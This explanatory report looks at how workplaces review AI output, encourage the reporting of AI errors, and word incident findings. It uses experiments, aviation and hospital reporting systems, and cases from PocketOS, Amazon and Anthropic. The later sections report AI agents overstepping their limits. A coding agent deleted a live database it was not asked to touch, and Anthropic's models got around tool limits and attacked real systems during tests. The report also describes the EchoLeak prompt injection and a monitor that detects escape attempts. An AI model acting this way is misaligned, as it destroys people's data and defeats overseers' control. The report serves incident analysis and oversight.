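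Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect on harsh marks largely to assumed competence. How able teachers considered the grader accounts for about 73% of the effect, and how responsible they considered it accounts for about 47%. These shares overlap because the researchers tested each factor separately. They interpret the result to mean that teachers thought the AI was more competent than a colleague and so let its harsh mark stand. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, for both harsh and lenient marks. The gap was smaller for harsh marks, so a strict mark may have made the AI look a little less incompetent. That alone seems unlikely to make teachers defer to the AI more than to a person they rated higher. The teachers also rated the grader after choosing their own mark, and Goulas and colleagues call this part of the evidence suggestive.

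A third possible explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less because others could act instead. If a second person is going to check the documents, the first has less reason to be thorough. But in Wiles and colleagues' experiment, managers decided whether to request another review only after finishing their own, so they could have relied on one only if they had already assumed it would happen. Managers with AI on the chart also moved accountability mostly to the AI, and slightly less of it went to the organisation's leadership. That looks more like a transfer of responsibility than a general spreading of it. The teachers' experiment provides little evidence about diffusion, because each teacher worked alone and nobody else was due to look at the mark.

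People may also check less because checking isn't worth the effort to them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* models a worker who decides how much to delegate and how much to verify, and whose employer judges only the results. The worker has to do the checking but may not bear the full consequences of an error. In the model, a tiny difference in how reliably two workers can verify an AI's output can lead them to behave very differently, and those who rationally check less can end up doing worse work even though the AI has made the task easier. This can happen without a misleading label or a psychological bias. For example, a clerk judged only on the number of invoices sent would have little reason to check each address, whatever the firm called the assistant.

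No experiment has varied these causes separately. To test shifted accountability, a researcher could tell half the managers beforehand that they would personally have to explain any missed error. To test assumed competence, the researcher could show managers the same record of past mistakes for the AI tool and the AI employee.

### Who should review an AI agent's work

Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms give each agent a human owner who answers for its work, and set minimum standards for review. Kropp told Rogelberg that they do not object to naming agents or putting them on the org chart, as long as firms manage the effects. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, advises treating agents more like employees, by which he means giving them defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation while humans stay responsible for oversight. The two sides disagree more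 about the label than about what managers should do. Naming an owner is easy and sensible, but neither experiment tested whether it makes anyone check more carefully.

The owner also needs enough time to review. Even without the "AI employee" label, managers in the AI tool group caught only 41% of the planted errors on average. Changing the label would at best recover the 7 points lost among managers with AI on the chart. More time, a shorter list of things to check or a second reviewer could well help more.

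A second review might make up for the weaker first one. Asking for help was the right decision for any manager who had caught fewer than half of the errors, as the average manager had, although Kropp described the extra requests as "passing the buck" and O'Donnell wrote that they cancel out the time AI saves. Among managers with AI on the chart, the "AI employee" label raised the share whose decision matched the quality of their review by about 17 percentage points. Their decisions did not match their own assessment of their work any better, so they may have been right by accident.

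To estimate roughly what this could mean, suppose that 100 sets of documents contain one error each, that second reviewers catch 40% of the errors that reach them, and that managers ask for a second review equally often whether or not they missed the error themselves.

| | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the first reviewer catches | 37 | 30 |
| Sets sent to a second reviewer | 50 | 72 |
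| Errors the second reviewer catches | 13 | 20 |
| Total caught | 50 | 50 |

On these assumptions, the same number of errors gets through, but second reviewers have 44% more work. If the label also weakens the second review so that it catches only 30%, the total caught for the "AI employee" falls to about 45. A firm that relies on second reviews should therefore make sure somebody has time for them. Requesting one should also have some downside for the manager, since nearly every manager asked for a second review when there was none.

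Reviewers might also do better if they wrote down their own answer before seeing the AI's, because the teachers' marks clustered around the one already given. This is a guess, and the experiment did not test it. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (2025), a separate trial registered by Goulas and colleagues, comes closer to testing it. Some teachers would see no suggestion from the AI, some would see its suggested mark, and some would see the mark with a short reason. Some of the suggestions would be wrong, so the trial could show whether a reason helps teachers tell good advice from bad. The registration had no results when it was last updated in October 2025.

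Reviewers should also look at cases where an AI has been too strict. A firm that worries about overspending might check every refund its AI assistant approves but none that the assistant refuses. If office workers behave like the Greek teachers, they may be less willing to overturn a wrong refusal from an AI than the same refusal from a colleague.

Finally, a firm can choose reviewers by testing them rather than by their seniority or their opinion of AI. The printing firm could plant errors, as Wiles and colleagues did. The owner might put wrong addresses on ten of a month's draft invoices, set the email program to hold those ten back, and count how many the clerk catches. If she catches nine, she can keep checking alone, but if she catches four, the firm needs a better check, such as the confirmation step that the office manager switched off in January.

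## Does fear of blame stop people from reporting AI errors?

Suppose the clerk notices that an invoice has already gone to the wrong Harlow. She can tell the owner of the printing firm, or she can keep quiet, resend the invoice and ask Harlow Ltd to delete the email. Keeping quiet is quicker, but then nobody tells the supplier that the assistant takes the first match.

Evidence from aviation and hospitals suggests that people are less likely to report errors when they fear punishment. Surveys indicate that some employees are also afraid to report problems with AI. But no known experiment has tested whether people report the same error more readily when it is attributed to an agent, a tool or themselves.

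### What the clerk and the customer risk

The clerk was using the assistant, so a report about its error is partly a report about her. She could get a reprimand or just look less capable. *Does employees' proactive error sharing impair or enhance leader trust*, in the Journal of Management Studies, reports that when employees own up to errors, leaders may think less of their ability but more of their integrity.

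In many offices, reporting the error would also reveal that she had used AI. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) cites research in which people trusted colleagues less and thought them less competent after learning that they had used AI.

Customers don't risk their jobs by reporting an error, but they may not know there is one to report. Harlow & Sons never saw the invoice. Harlow Ltd did, but may prefer not to admit that it saw its rival's prices. Both companies may also be unaware that software chose the address. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers, found that 25.9% of clients expected to be told about AI use without asking, while 8.6% of workers said they would volunteer it.

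### What pilots get in return for a report

The best-known system for protecting people who report errors is in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates and can punish pilots, set it up in the mid-1970s. According to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*, the investigation of a 1974 airline crash had revealed that people in aviation were not sharing information.

The FAA decided that people would report more if somebody else received the reports, and gave the job to the space agency NASA. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains how NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works:

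1. A pilot, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. NASA stamps the strip that carries the reporter's name and sends it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
3. NASA deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or other people in the account.
4. NASA analyses the reports and publishes what it learns. The FAA does not ask who sent them and does not use them to punish anyone.

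Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions. NASA passes these to the authorities with the names still attached.

The receipt matters if the FAA learns of a violation some other way. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she should have become aware of it. The violation must also have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

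AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that pilots often file reports to get this waiver. That is fairly direct evidence that protection attracts reports, though it doesn't show how many pilots would have reported without the waiver. NASA (2017) says the system is meant for detecting safety issues and forming hypotheses, not for whistleblowing or enforcement.

A firm with one accounts clerk can't copy all of this, because everyone would know who had written the report, but it can still promise not to punish her. Some airlines make a similar promise to their own staff. According to the FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs*, 262 operators have programmes run jointly by the employer, the FAA and usually a third party such as a union.

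### Why better-led hospital units recorded more errors

In the 1990s the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson expected hospital units with good leadership and teamwork to make fewer medication errors. Her 1996 paper, summarised in Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, found the reverse.

She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports from staff. Error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Units whose members rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

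The pattern remained after Edmondson accounted for how sick the patients were. She proposed that the number of detected errors depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to report them. Staff in the better-led units may have hidden fewer of their errors.

Two further results support her. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that came to light only because someone reported them, but 0.31 and not statistically significant for errors that investigators could also find in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey answers, spent time in each unit and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking largely matched the error rates, although one unit was clearly out of place. According to Harvard Magazine, a nurse in one of the punitive units described being made to feel "like a two-year-old who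 had been bad".

Eight units is a very small sample. A direct measure of willingness to report had a weaker correlation with detected errors (0.55), and it was not significant. Edmondson also acknowledged that she could not separate actual errors from detected ones. Her study is therefore evidence that openness affects reporting, but not that open units are safer.

The same problem would affect any firm that judged its AI systems by counting error reports. Suppose one office has 20 AI errors in a month and reports 4, while another has 10 and reports 8. The first office would appear to have half as many errors as the second, although it has twice as many.

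Health workers in later surveys also cited fear, but gave other reasons for not reporting errors. The review *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* includes a survey of 251 nurses in Iran. About half had experienced an error, and 71% had not reported it. They worried about blame, demotion and financial penalties, but also had no training in how to report and got no feedback when they did. In a Jordanian survey in the same review, about half of the nurses thought that a medication error had to be serious to be worth reporting.

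*How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* describes mental health staff in England who believed the main purpose of incident reports was to find someone to blame. Ambulance staff in another study said reporting had improved as they came to feel supported by their employers.

### Where blameless review draws the line

A blameless review looks for causes to fix and does not punish honest errors, but it does not excuse everything. The aviation waiver covers inadvertent violations but not deliberate ones, and some hospitals make a similar distinction.

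Julie Morath introduced blame-free reporting when she was chief operating officer of a children's hospital in Minneapolis. She also publicised what the hospital would still punish, including reckless behaviour, alcohol use, and knowingly working far beyond one's limits without asking for help. This made the promise more credible, because people who don't know what will be punished can't tell whether it is safe to report an error.

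Morath also changed the hospital's vocabulary, replacing "errors" with "accidents" and "investigations" with "analysis". She changed the rules at the same time, so the hospital's experience cannot show whether the new words made a difference.

The line depends on what people knew and chose, so the same action can fall on either side. The table applies this to the printing firm.

| What someone did | How a blameless review would probably treat it |
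|---|---|
| The clerk typed "Harlow" without thinking of the second customer | Honest error: fix the list or the search |
| The clerk approved forty emails unread because she had ten minutes to send them | Mainly a problem with the workload |
| The clerk had plenty of time, knew she had to read them and chose not to | Possibly reckless, depending on whether she understood the risk |
| The office manager switched off the confirmation step, believing it was redundant | Honest misjudgement: change who can alter the setting |
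| The office manager left it off after hearing that invoices were going astray | Reckless, unless she had a good reason |

The third row is the difficult one for AI because people who use a reliable system gradually stop checking it, and may not notice that they have stopped. If a firm treats every failure to read an email as recklessness, its employees will report very few of these failures.

A promise that covers only honest error also leaves out employees who were breaking a rule when the AI made its mistake. In a survey by the AI company Writer, 16% of employees said they used AI systems their employer had explicitly banned. If one of those systems sends a customer the wrong price, the employee cannot report the error without admitting the breach. A firm could choose not to punish anyone who reports such an error promptly, but that would make the ban harder to enforce.

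### Fear of criticising the AI

The same survey, by WRITER, which sells AI agents to large companies, has the most direct figures on fear of reporting AI problems. It covered 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives in the United States, Britain, Ireland and mainland Europe between December 2025 and January 2026. HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reports that 28% of employees had seen AI produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour because they feared retaliation, while 90% of executives thought employees were comfortable raising concerns.

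These figures come from a vendor, and every employee in the sample already used generative AI at work. They also measure how safe people felt, which may not match whether they reported errors. The survey can't show that AI makes the fear worse because it didn't ask a matching question about other kinds of error.

It does point to a fear that the hospital studies cover less, that of being punished for criticising the AI rather than for making a mistake. According to HRreview, the company warned that employees might stay silent to avoid seeming resistant to innovation. An experiment described in TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* suggests that this fear can be reasonable. Managers gave smaller bonuses to people who did not follow an AI's advice, even when they made better decisions.

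Employees may also fear looking too dependent on AI. In an experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when an evaluator could see their reliance, and they performed worse. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) argues that hiding AI use can lead to "organisational silences", in which nobody shares experiences or concerns. It cites research in which people reported up to 40% lower AI use for themselves than for others.

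Some people don't report AI errors because they don't know how. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* (Popa, Gîndac and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 109 healthcare staff in Romania. Those who knew more about who is responsible for an AI error were more confident that they could explain, document and report one (a correlation of 0.49). The sample came from one institutional network, and the correlation does not show that teaching people the rules would lead to more reports. Still, the finding is a reason not to attribute every unreported error to fear.

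### Does it help to say that the agent did it?

Describing an error as the AI's own action could either encourage or discourage reporting. A clerk who can say "The assistant sent the invoice to the wrong customer" accuses nobody, so she may feel free to report the error. But if she sees the mistake as the assistant's, she may also feel that reporting it is somebody else's job.

*When AI Gets It Wrong* (Ur Rehman and Chen, 2025) addresses the closely related question of how the attribution of an error affects whether employees contest an AI's output. It also considers psychological safety, the term Edmondson's later work popularized for the sense that one can speak up without being punished. Ur Rehman and Chen describe their work as the first of its kind in information systems research, but the paper is short and sets out the question without settling it. For now, both predictions depend on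 indirect evidence.

The aviation and hospital evidence favours the first prediction, since people seem to report more when they expect less blame. Employers often attribute AI errors to the employee, which gives employees little reason to report them. In a poll by Resume.org, covered in HRD's *Workers' AI errors proving costly to employers*, 70% of 1,146 American managers said that someone they managed had made at least one AI-related error in the past year.

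But agent wording may not protect the clerk, because readers can still blame her. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* found that observers assigned more responsibility to an employee who worked with an AI than to one who worked with a colleague. If the clerk expects this, agent wording will not reassure her much. A promise from the owner not to blame her would address her fear directly.

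A study of everyday problems in hospitals gives some support to the second prediction. Anita Tucker, working with Edmondson, observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals. Most of the failures the nurses met were problems like missing supplies or information, which are less embarrassing to discuss than their own mistakes. Yet they handled 93% of failures with a quick fix and told someone who might be able to prevent a repeat in only 7%, even on a generous definition of who that might be. They were short of time, and their profession valued solving problems without bothering other people. Removing the accusation is therefore not enough to get a report if reporting is slow and nobody expects it.

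The experiment by Wiles and colleagues gives mixed evidence. Among managers whose firms list AI agents on an organisational chart, those who thought an "AI employee" had written the documents accepted less accountability, which fits the second prediction. They also asked for another review more often, which resembles speaking up, although a manager can ask for a review without admitting to a particular mistake.

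These managers also caught fewer errors (30% rather than 37%). If that difference is real, people would have to report the errors they notice about 23% more often under the agent label to produce the same number of reports.

Calling AI a tool can also encourage silence. A few freelancers in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* would not disclose AI use, and one reason was that "it's just a tool". *The Fabricated Front* (2026) found that workers could describe undisclosed AI use as efficiency rather than concealment when the finished work was good enough. A clerk who thinks of the assistant as a tool may correct its mistake as she would her own typo, without fear and without telling anyone.

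An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would plant the same errors in everyone's work, so they knew how many there were to report. They would attribute the errors to an agent, a tool or the participant, and promise half of the participants that nobody would be punished. If attributing errors to an agent increased reports only among people without that promise, it probably did so by reducing fear. If it reduced reports even among people with the promise, they more likely thought the errors were not theirs to report.

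### Who asks for the report

Who or what receives a report may matter as much as how it is worded. In three experiments with imagined workplaces, *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders* found that employees were more willing to speak up to an algorithmic manager than to a human one. Workers in *The Fabricated Front* told an AI interviewer about practices they kept from managers and clients. A clerk might therefore find it easier to report an error to software than to the owner, if she trusts that the owner will not use the report against her.

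People may be less critical of software when it asks them to rate its own performance. In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues had people take a lesson from a computer and then rate the computer's performance. Those who answered on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6 out of 10, while those who answered on an identical computer in another room gave it 4.5. People seemed to be sparing the computer's feelings, as they might with a teacher who asks "How did I do?" The finding became a foundation of the theory that people treat computers as social actors.

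The original experiment had only ten people in each group, and the effect has not replicated well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people, and both groups averaged 5.7. She suggests that people respond this way only to technology that is new to them, though her participants may also have assumed that the two computers were connected. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?* records a failed attempt to find a similar effect with robots. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults under 30 no longer treat computers socially, but that those aged about 43 to 51 still do.

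No known study has repeated the politeness experiment with current chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will treat chatbots socially because chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer, but it does not test politeness. A supplier whose assistant asks users "Did I get that right?" could check whether politeness affects the answers by asking some users the same question on a separate form.

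Customers and other outside users are probably deterred less by fear of blame than by the effort of reporting and the sense that it is pointless. The lawsuit against UnitedHealth that Killoran and Park describe alleges that the insurer counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing when its algorithm denied them care, though the company denies wrongdoing. *The ethical challenges of personalized digital health* argues that anyone who uses a health system, including patients, should be able to report an apparent fault without blame, even if the cause turns out to be a misunderstanding. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) advises developers to remind users that they can give feedback and that it helps improve the AI. The printing firm could add a line to its invoices asking anyone who receives one by mistake to report it, although Harlow Ltd might still stay silent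 because it benefits from seeing its rival's prices.

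## What an incident report should say the AI did

After the clerk tells the owner about the Harlow invoice, someone has to write down what happened and decide what to change. The subject of the main sentence tends to suggest the repair. "The assistant chose the wrong Harlow" suggests contacting the supplier, while "The clerk, using the assistant, chose the wrong Harlow" suggests a reminder to type full names. "The customer list held two Harlows, and nobody had to confirm the address" suggests changing the list and the settings. All three repairs might help, but a busy firm may stop after the first one it thinks of.

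The experiments on wording mostly measured blame and trust, not repairs, so the best evidence here comes from real incidents. PocketOS, Amazon and Anthropic published accounts of AI errors in 2026, and some of the companies involved also described what they changed. These cases show what each wording left out, but they can't prove that a wording caused a particular repair.

### A method for finding the causes

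Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the organisation's practices down to the final unsafe act. They sort the causes of an AI agent's error into three groups:

- *System factors* are choices that developers made before the agent received the task. They include the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions that apply every time), and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its user and its tools.
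- *Contextual factors* are the conditions of the particular job: how clear the task was, what the agent's tools allowed it to do, and what information it had.
- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent handled the job. It may fail in observation, understanding, decision-making or the execution of an action.

Cognitive errors arise from the other two groups. Ezell and colleagues use the term for faults in an agent's visible behaviour and do not assume that it thinks like a human. A report can therefore say that the assistant "misunderstood" a request without taking a side on whether software has a mind.

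Distinguishing the four kinds of cognitive error matters because each needs a different fix, even when the result is the same. In the invoice case, all four would produce the same email to Harlow Ltd.

| Error | What might have happened | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The search returned one Harlow, so the assistant never had the other record | Make the search return every match |
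| Understanding | The assistant had both records but treated them as one customer | Give each customer a number |
| Decision | It distinguished the two customers and picked one without asking | Make it ask when two names match |
| Execution | It picked Harlow & Sons but filled in the other address | Fix the step that fills in addresses |

To tell these apart, an investigator needs more than the email. Ezell and colleagues list the records that bear on each group of causes:

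| Cause | Most useful records |
|---|---|
| System factors | The system prompt, logs from the scaffolding, technical documentation and a list of recent changes |
| Contextual factors | The user's instructions, the information the agent received, and each tool's permissions, condition and error messages |
| Cognitive errors | The agent's actions and its reasoning trace, the text that some models write while working through a task |

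Actions and reasoning traces can also help with the first two groups. But a trace does not always match the process that produced the action, so investigators may need to rerun the same version of the system under the same conditions.

Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, to show what happens without such records. An attacker's email could make Copilot reveal confidential information. Outsiders relying on public sources could not tell whether Copilot had made an error of understanding, by mistaking the attacker's instructions for the user's, or an error of decision, by recognising them as malicious and following them anyway. They also could not tell whether Microsoft's fix addressed the right error.

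Records may also be missing by the time anyone asks for them. In 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements under which it normally stored nothing. If Harlow & Sons complained after two months, the records that could explain what happened might be gone. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep full logs for an initial period, and for longer when they are needed for an investigation. Because logs can contain private information, the incident report should include only a redacted version.

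The framework covers the decisions of the people around the agent in less detail. The office manager's decision to switch off the confirmation step would appear as part of the assistant's context, with no separate place to record who made it or why. Brinsa usefully supplements the framework by separating three layers of human decisions. Developers set the agent's default behaviour, the organisation that deploys it supplies the access, and the user makes the request. If an agent discloses private data while answering a complaint, all three layers may have contributed, even if the user asked only for a draft.

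### PocketOS: one deletion, three findings

PocketOS makes booking and customer-record software for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, it was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system for testing changes. Within seconds, it deleted the company's live database.

Two first-hand accounts describe what happened. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave the view of PocketOS's founder the next day. A few days later, Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gave the view of Railway, the company that hosted the data. They agree on the main events:

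1. The agent ran into a problem and decided to delete a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
2. It used an access key that PocketOS had stored for another purpose, and that allowed far more than this purpose required.
3. Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately, without asking anyone to confirm it. The same action on Railway's dashboard would have allowed 48 hours to undo it.
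4. PocketOS also lost access to its recent backups.

Crane restored a three-month-old copy. When customers arrived that Saturday to collect their rental cars, the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane confirmed this.

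The accounts differ on two points that affect the repair. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab replied that keys with narrower permissions existed, but admitted that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that the backups had been deleted along with the database, whereas Abdelwahab explained that they had only looked unavailable and that Railway kept further copies elsewhere. Crane wrote before the recovery, so his account was out of date within days. An incident report therefore needs a date and someone to revise it when the facts change.

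The same event supports three accurate findings:

| Wording | Finding | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The coding agent deleted the live database, which nobody had asked it to do | Change the model, its training or its instructions |
| Tool | PocketOS, using a coding agent, deleted its own live database | Change the user's practice: store keys out of the agent's reach and supervise its work |
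| Chain of causes | A key with excessive permissions was within the agent's reach. The agent chose to delete a volume, Railway's system did so at once, and PocketOS had no recent backup with another provider | Limit permissions, delay deletions and keep a separate backup |

#### What the agent wording explains

The agent wording shows that the deletion was the agent's idea, which the tool wording hides. That is also a good reason to examine the agent's instructions. Crane argued that the agent had broken explicit safety rules, and published what he called its confession. But the longer of the two rules the agent quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The other rule was a blunt order never to guess, which the agent admitted breaking. One clear instruction never to delete anything without permission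 might have worked better than these two rules, though Crane thinks written instructions should never be the only protection.

The confession is weak evidence of the cause because the agent wrote it after the deletion, when Crane asked for an explanation. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* notes that such text comes from patterns in the training data and the conversation. A reasoning trace from before the deletion would be better evidence. The part of the message Crane quoted admits fault without expressing regret, although several headlines called the message an apology.

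Applying the framework separates what the two accounts establish from what an investigator would still need to find out.

| Type of cause | What the accounts support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| System factor | Written rules and Cursor's safeguards did not prevent the deletion | Cursor's full instructions, and a log showing whether its safeguards ran |
| Contextual factor | The key allowed too much, and the deletion took effect at once | A record of the options on screen when PocketOS created the key |
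| Observation | The agent later wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation | A log of what it did read |
| Understanding | It later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the test copy | Its reasoning before the deletion |
| Decision | It chose deletion instead of asking | The alternatives it considered, if any |
| Execution | No sign of an error, since the command worked | Nothing obvious |

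The contextual factors are the best supported, because Crane and Railway agreed on them despite having opposing interests. It is plausible that the agent made a mistaken assumption, but the evidence for this is largely the agent's own later statement.

Agent wording can also confuse readers about who can make the repair. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) called the agent "culpable" and said that Anthropic operates Cursor, while 6abc described Cursor as Railway's. In Crane's account, Cursor and Railway are separate suppliers, and Anthropic provided the model. A customer who relied on either article could have complained to the wrong company.

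#### Who changed what

Some social media users adopted the tool view and argued that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. According to Information Age, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Both statements can be true, since nobody gave the agent the key directly but somebody at PocketOS had left it in a file the agent could read. Crane's article lists the failures of Cursor and Railway at length. His own company's part appears mainly in his advice to other Railway customers to check what their keys allow and keep another copy of their data.

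Railway, by contrast, blames "your AI" in its headline, yet the repairs in its article are to its own service. It now delays all deletions, including those of backups, by 48 hours, and says it will review how it presents the choice of keys. The headline's grammatical subject clearly did not determine the repair. Railway could not retrain Claude or reorganise PocketOS's files, so it changed what it controlled. The delay also protects customers if a tired engineer makes the same mistake.

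One practical test of a finding is therefore whether it mentions every party that could have prevented the error. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, names the agent in its title for the case and lists PocketOS as the deployer. Its summary adds the broad access key and Railway's part in the recovery, which gives readers a better starting point than the title alone. But Ezell and colleagues point out that such databases depend on public reports and voluntary submissions, so they usually lack the logs that would show why an agent acted as it did.

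### Amazon: "user error, not AI error"

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to GeekWire's summary, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in December. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it concluded that the best solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

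Amazon published a correction the next day. It attributed the December interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same problem. According to Amazon, only one service, which customers use to track their costs, had failed in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon had since begun requiring a second person's review for access to live systems.

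If the newspaper's sources were right, these accounts fit together. The permissions explain how Kiro was able to delete the environment, and Kiro's choice explains why it happened that day. In its correction, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro made this choice, and it didn't identify the "user", who might be the engineer who started Kiro, whoever set the permissions, or the manager who let engineers work without a second review.

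Some press coverage made the opposite omission. Gizmodo's headline, *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, presents the AI as the established cause and human error as Amazon's excuse. It leaves out the permissions and the engineers who let the agent work without intervention. The original story had included both the engineers and Amazon's explanation.

The two sides also disagreed about the second outage. Amazon called the claim that it had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the outage had happened elsewhere in Amazon. This correction did not settle whether an AI tool had contributed to it.

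In March the dispute turned to Amazon's shopping site. In a second correction, Amazon said that only one of several recent incidents had involved AI tools and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still wrote that "the cause was unrelated to AI" and that its systems had allowed a user error to spread too far.

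That conclusion makes sense only if the incident had a single cause and bad advice doesn't count as a cause. Amazon's own description includes at least four causes: an outdated page, a tool that based its advice on that page, an engineer who followed the advice, and systems that let the mistake spread. Amazon said it had updated its internal guidance, which deals with the first. Neither "AI caused the outage" nor "user error" would have led anyone to the outdated page.

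In *Epistemological Debt*, Ginac (2026) adds a management decision that neither correction mentions. In November 2025, an internal memo made Kiro Amazon's recommended coding tool and closed off support for outside alternatives. Amazon made review mandatory only after the December interruption. Ginac also observes that the reviews and updated guidance improve the engineers' working environment but do not test whether anyone understood the system that failed. He presents the link between the policy and the outages as an interpretation, since the public record does not show what the engineers knew. An incident report could likewise list the policy as a possible contributor to investigate.

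### Anthropic: when the model acts and the company observes

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four categories of cases in which its model Claude did something the company had not intended. Claude is the actor in all four. It ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data, and got around the limits of one of its own tools.

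Anthropic appears as "we", with different verbs. It observed the actions, briefed the White House, notified the government agencies involved, and decided not to name the affected organisations. It also judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year.

This division is accurate, but none of the four categories covers the decision to let Claude use the live web during tests. One of the main repairs was to reverse that decision by cutting live web access for Anthropic's internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Someone who read only the list of Claude's actions would more likely expect the company to retrain the model.

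A report that treated Claude as a tool would describe one finding as "Anthropic, while testing Claude on the live web, submitted a sensitive form to a real website." This wording makes it clearer who owes the website's owner an explanation, but hides that the company did not choose to submit the form. Moon's (2026) headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, says that the agents acted and links them to the company with the word "its". However, "tried to break into" suggests more determination than Anthropic's phrase "unintended model actions" does.

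#### Two explanations of the same earlier incidents

Anthropic had emphasised something different in July, when it disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company explained that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. That explanation is about how people set up the test, and the obvious fix is to check the connection.

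In September Anthropic called Claude's actions in these incidents "misaligned", meaning that the model's own behaviour was at fault. One reason for this judgment was an experiment in which researchers edited a record of one incident to give the model Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that the systems were real. If the models had attacked real systems only because they thought they were in a simulation, these signs should have stopped them. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

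Fixing the connection would therefore have solved only part of the problem. Anthropic added that the models had kept to the exercises they were given and had sometimes tried to stop, and that it thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. This is still the best example here of how to choose between findings, because the researchers changed one suspected cause and checked whether the error remained.

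The company's repairs now cover both explanations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent tests and found that models had used mistakes in how staff configured the environments, though without compromising any outside system. Because that finding includes both the model's action and the human error that made it possible, it gives the company reason to examine both.

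### What state laws require

The companies in these cases were largely free to choose what to publish and how to word it. American state laws on AI incidents apply to far fewer events and require little information about causes.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that develop the largest AI models. They have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition covers four kinds of event:

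- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people
- death or injury because the developer has lost control of a model
- a model's deception of its developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

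The state's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer can complete all four items without giving a cause or naming a responsible person.

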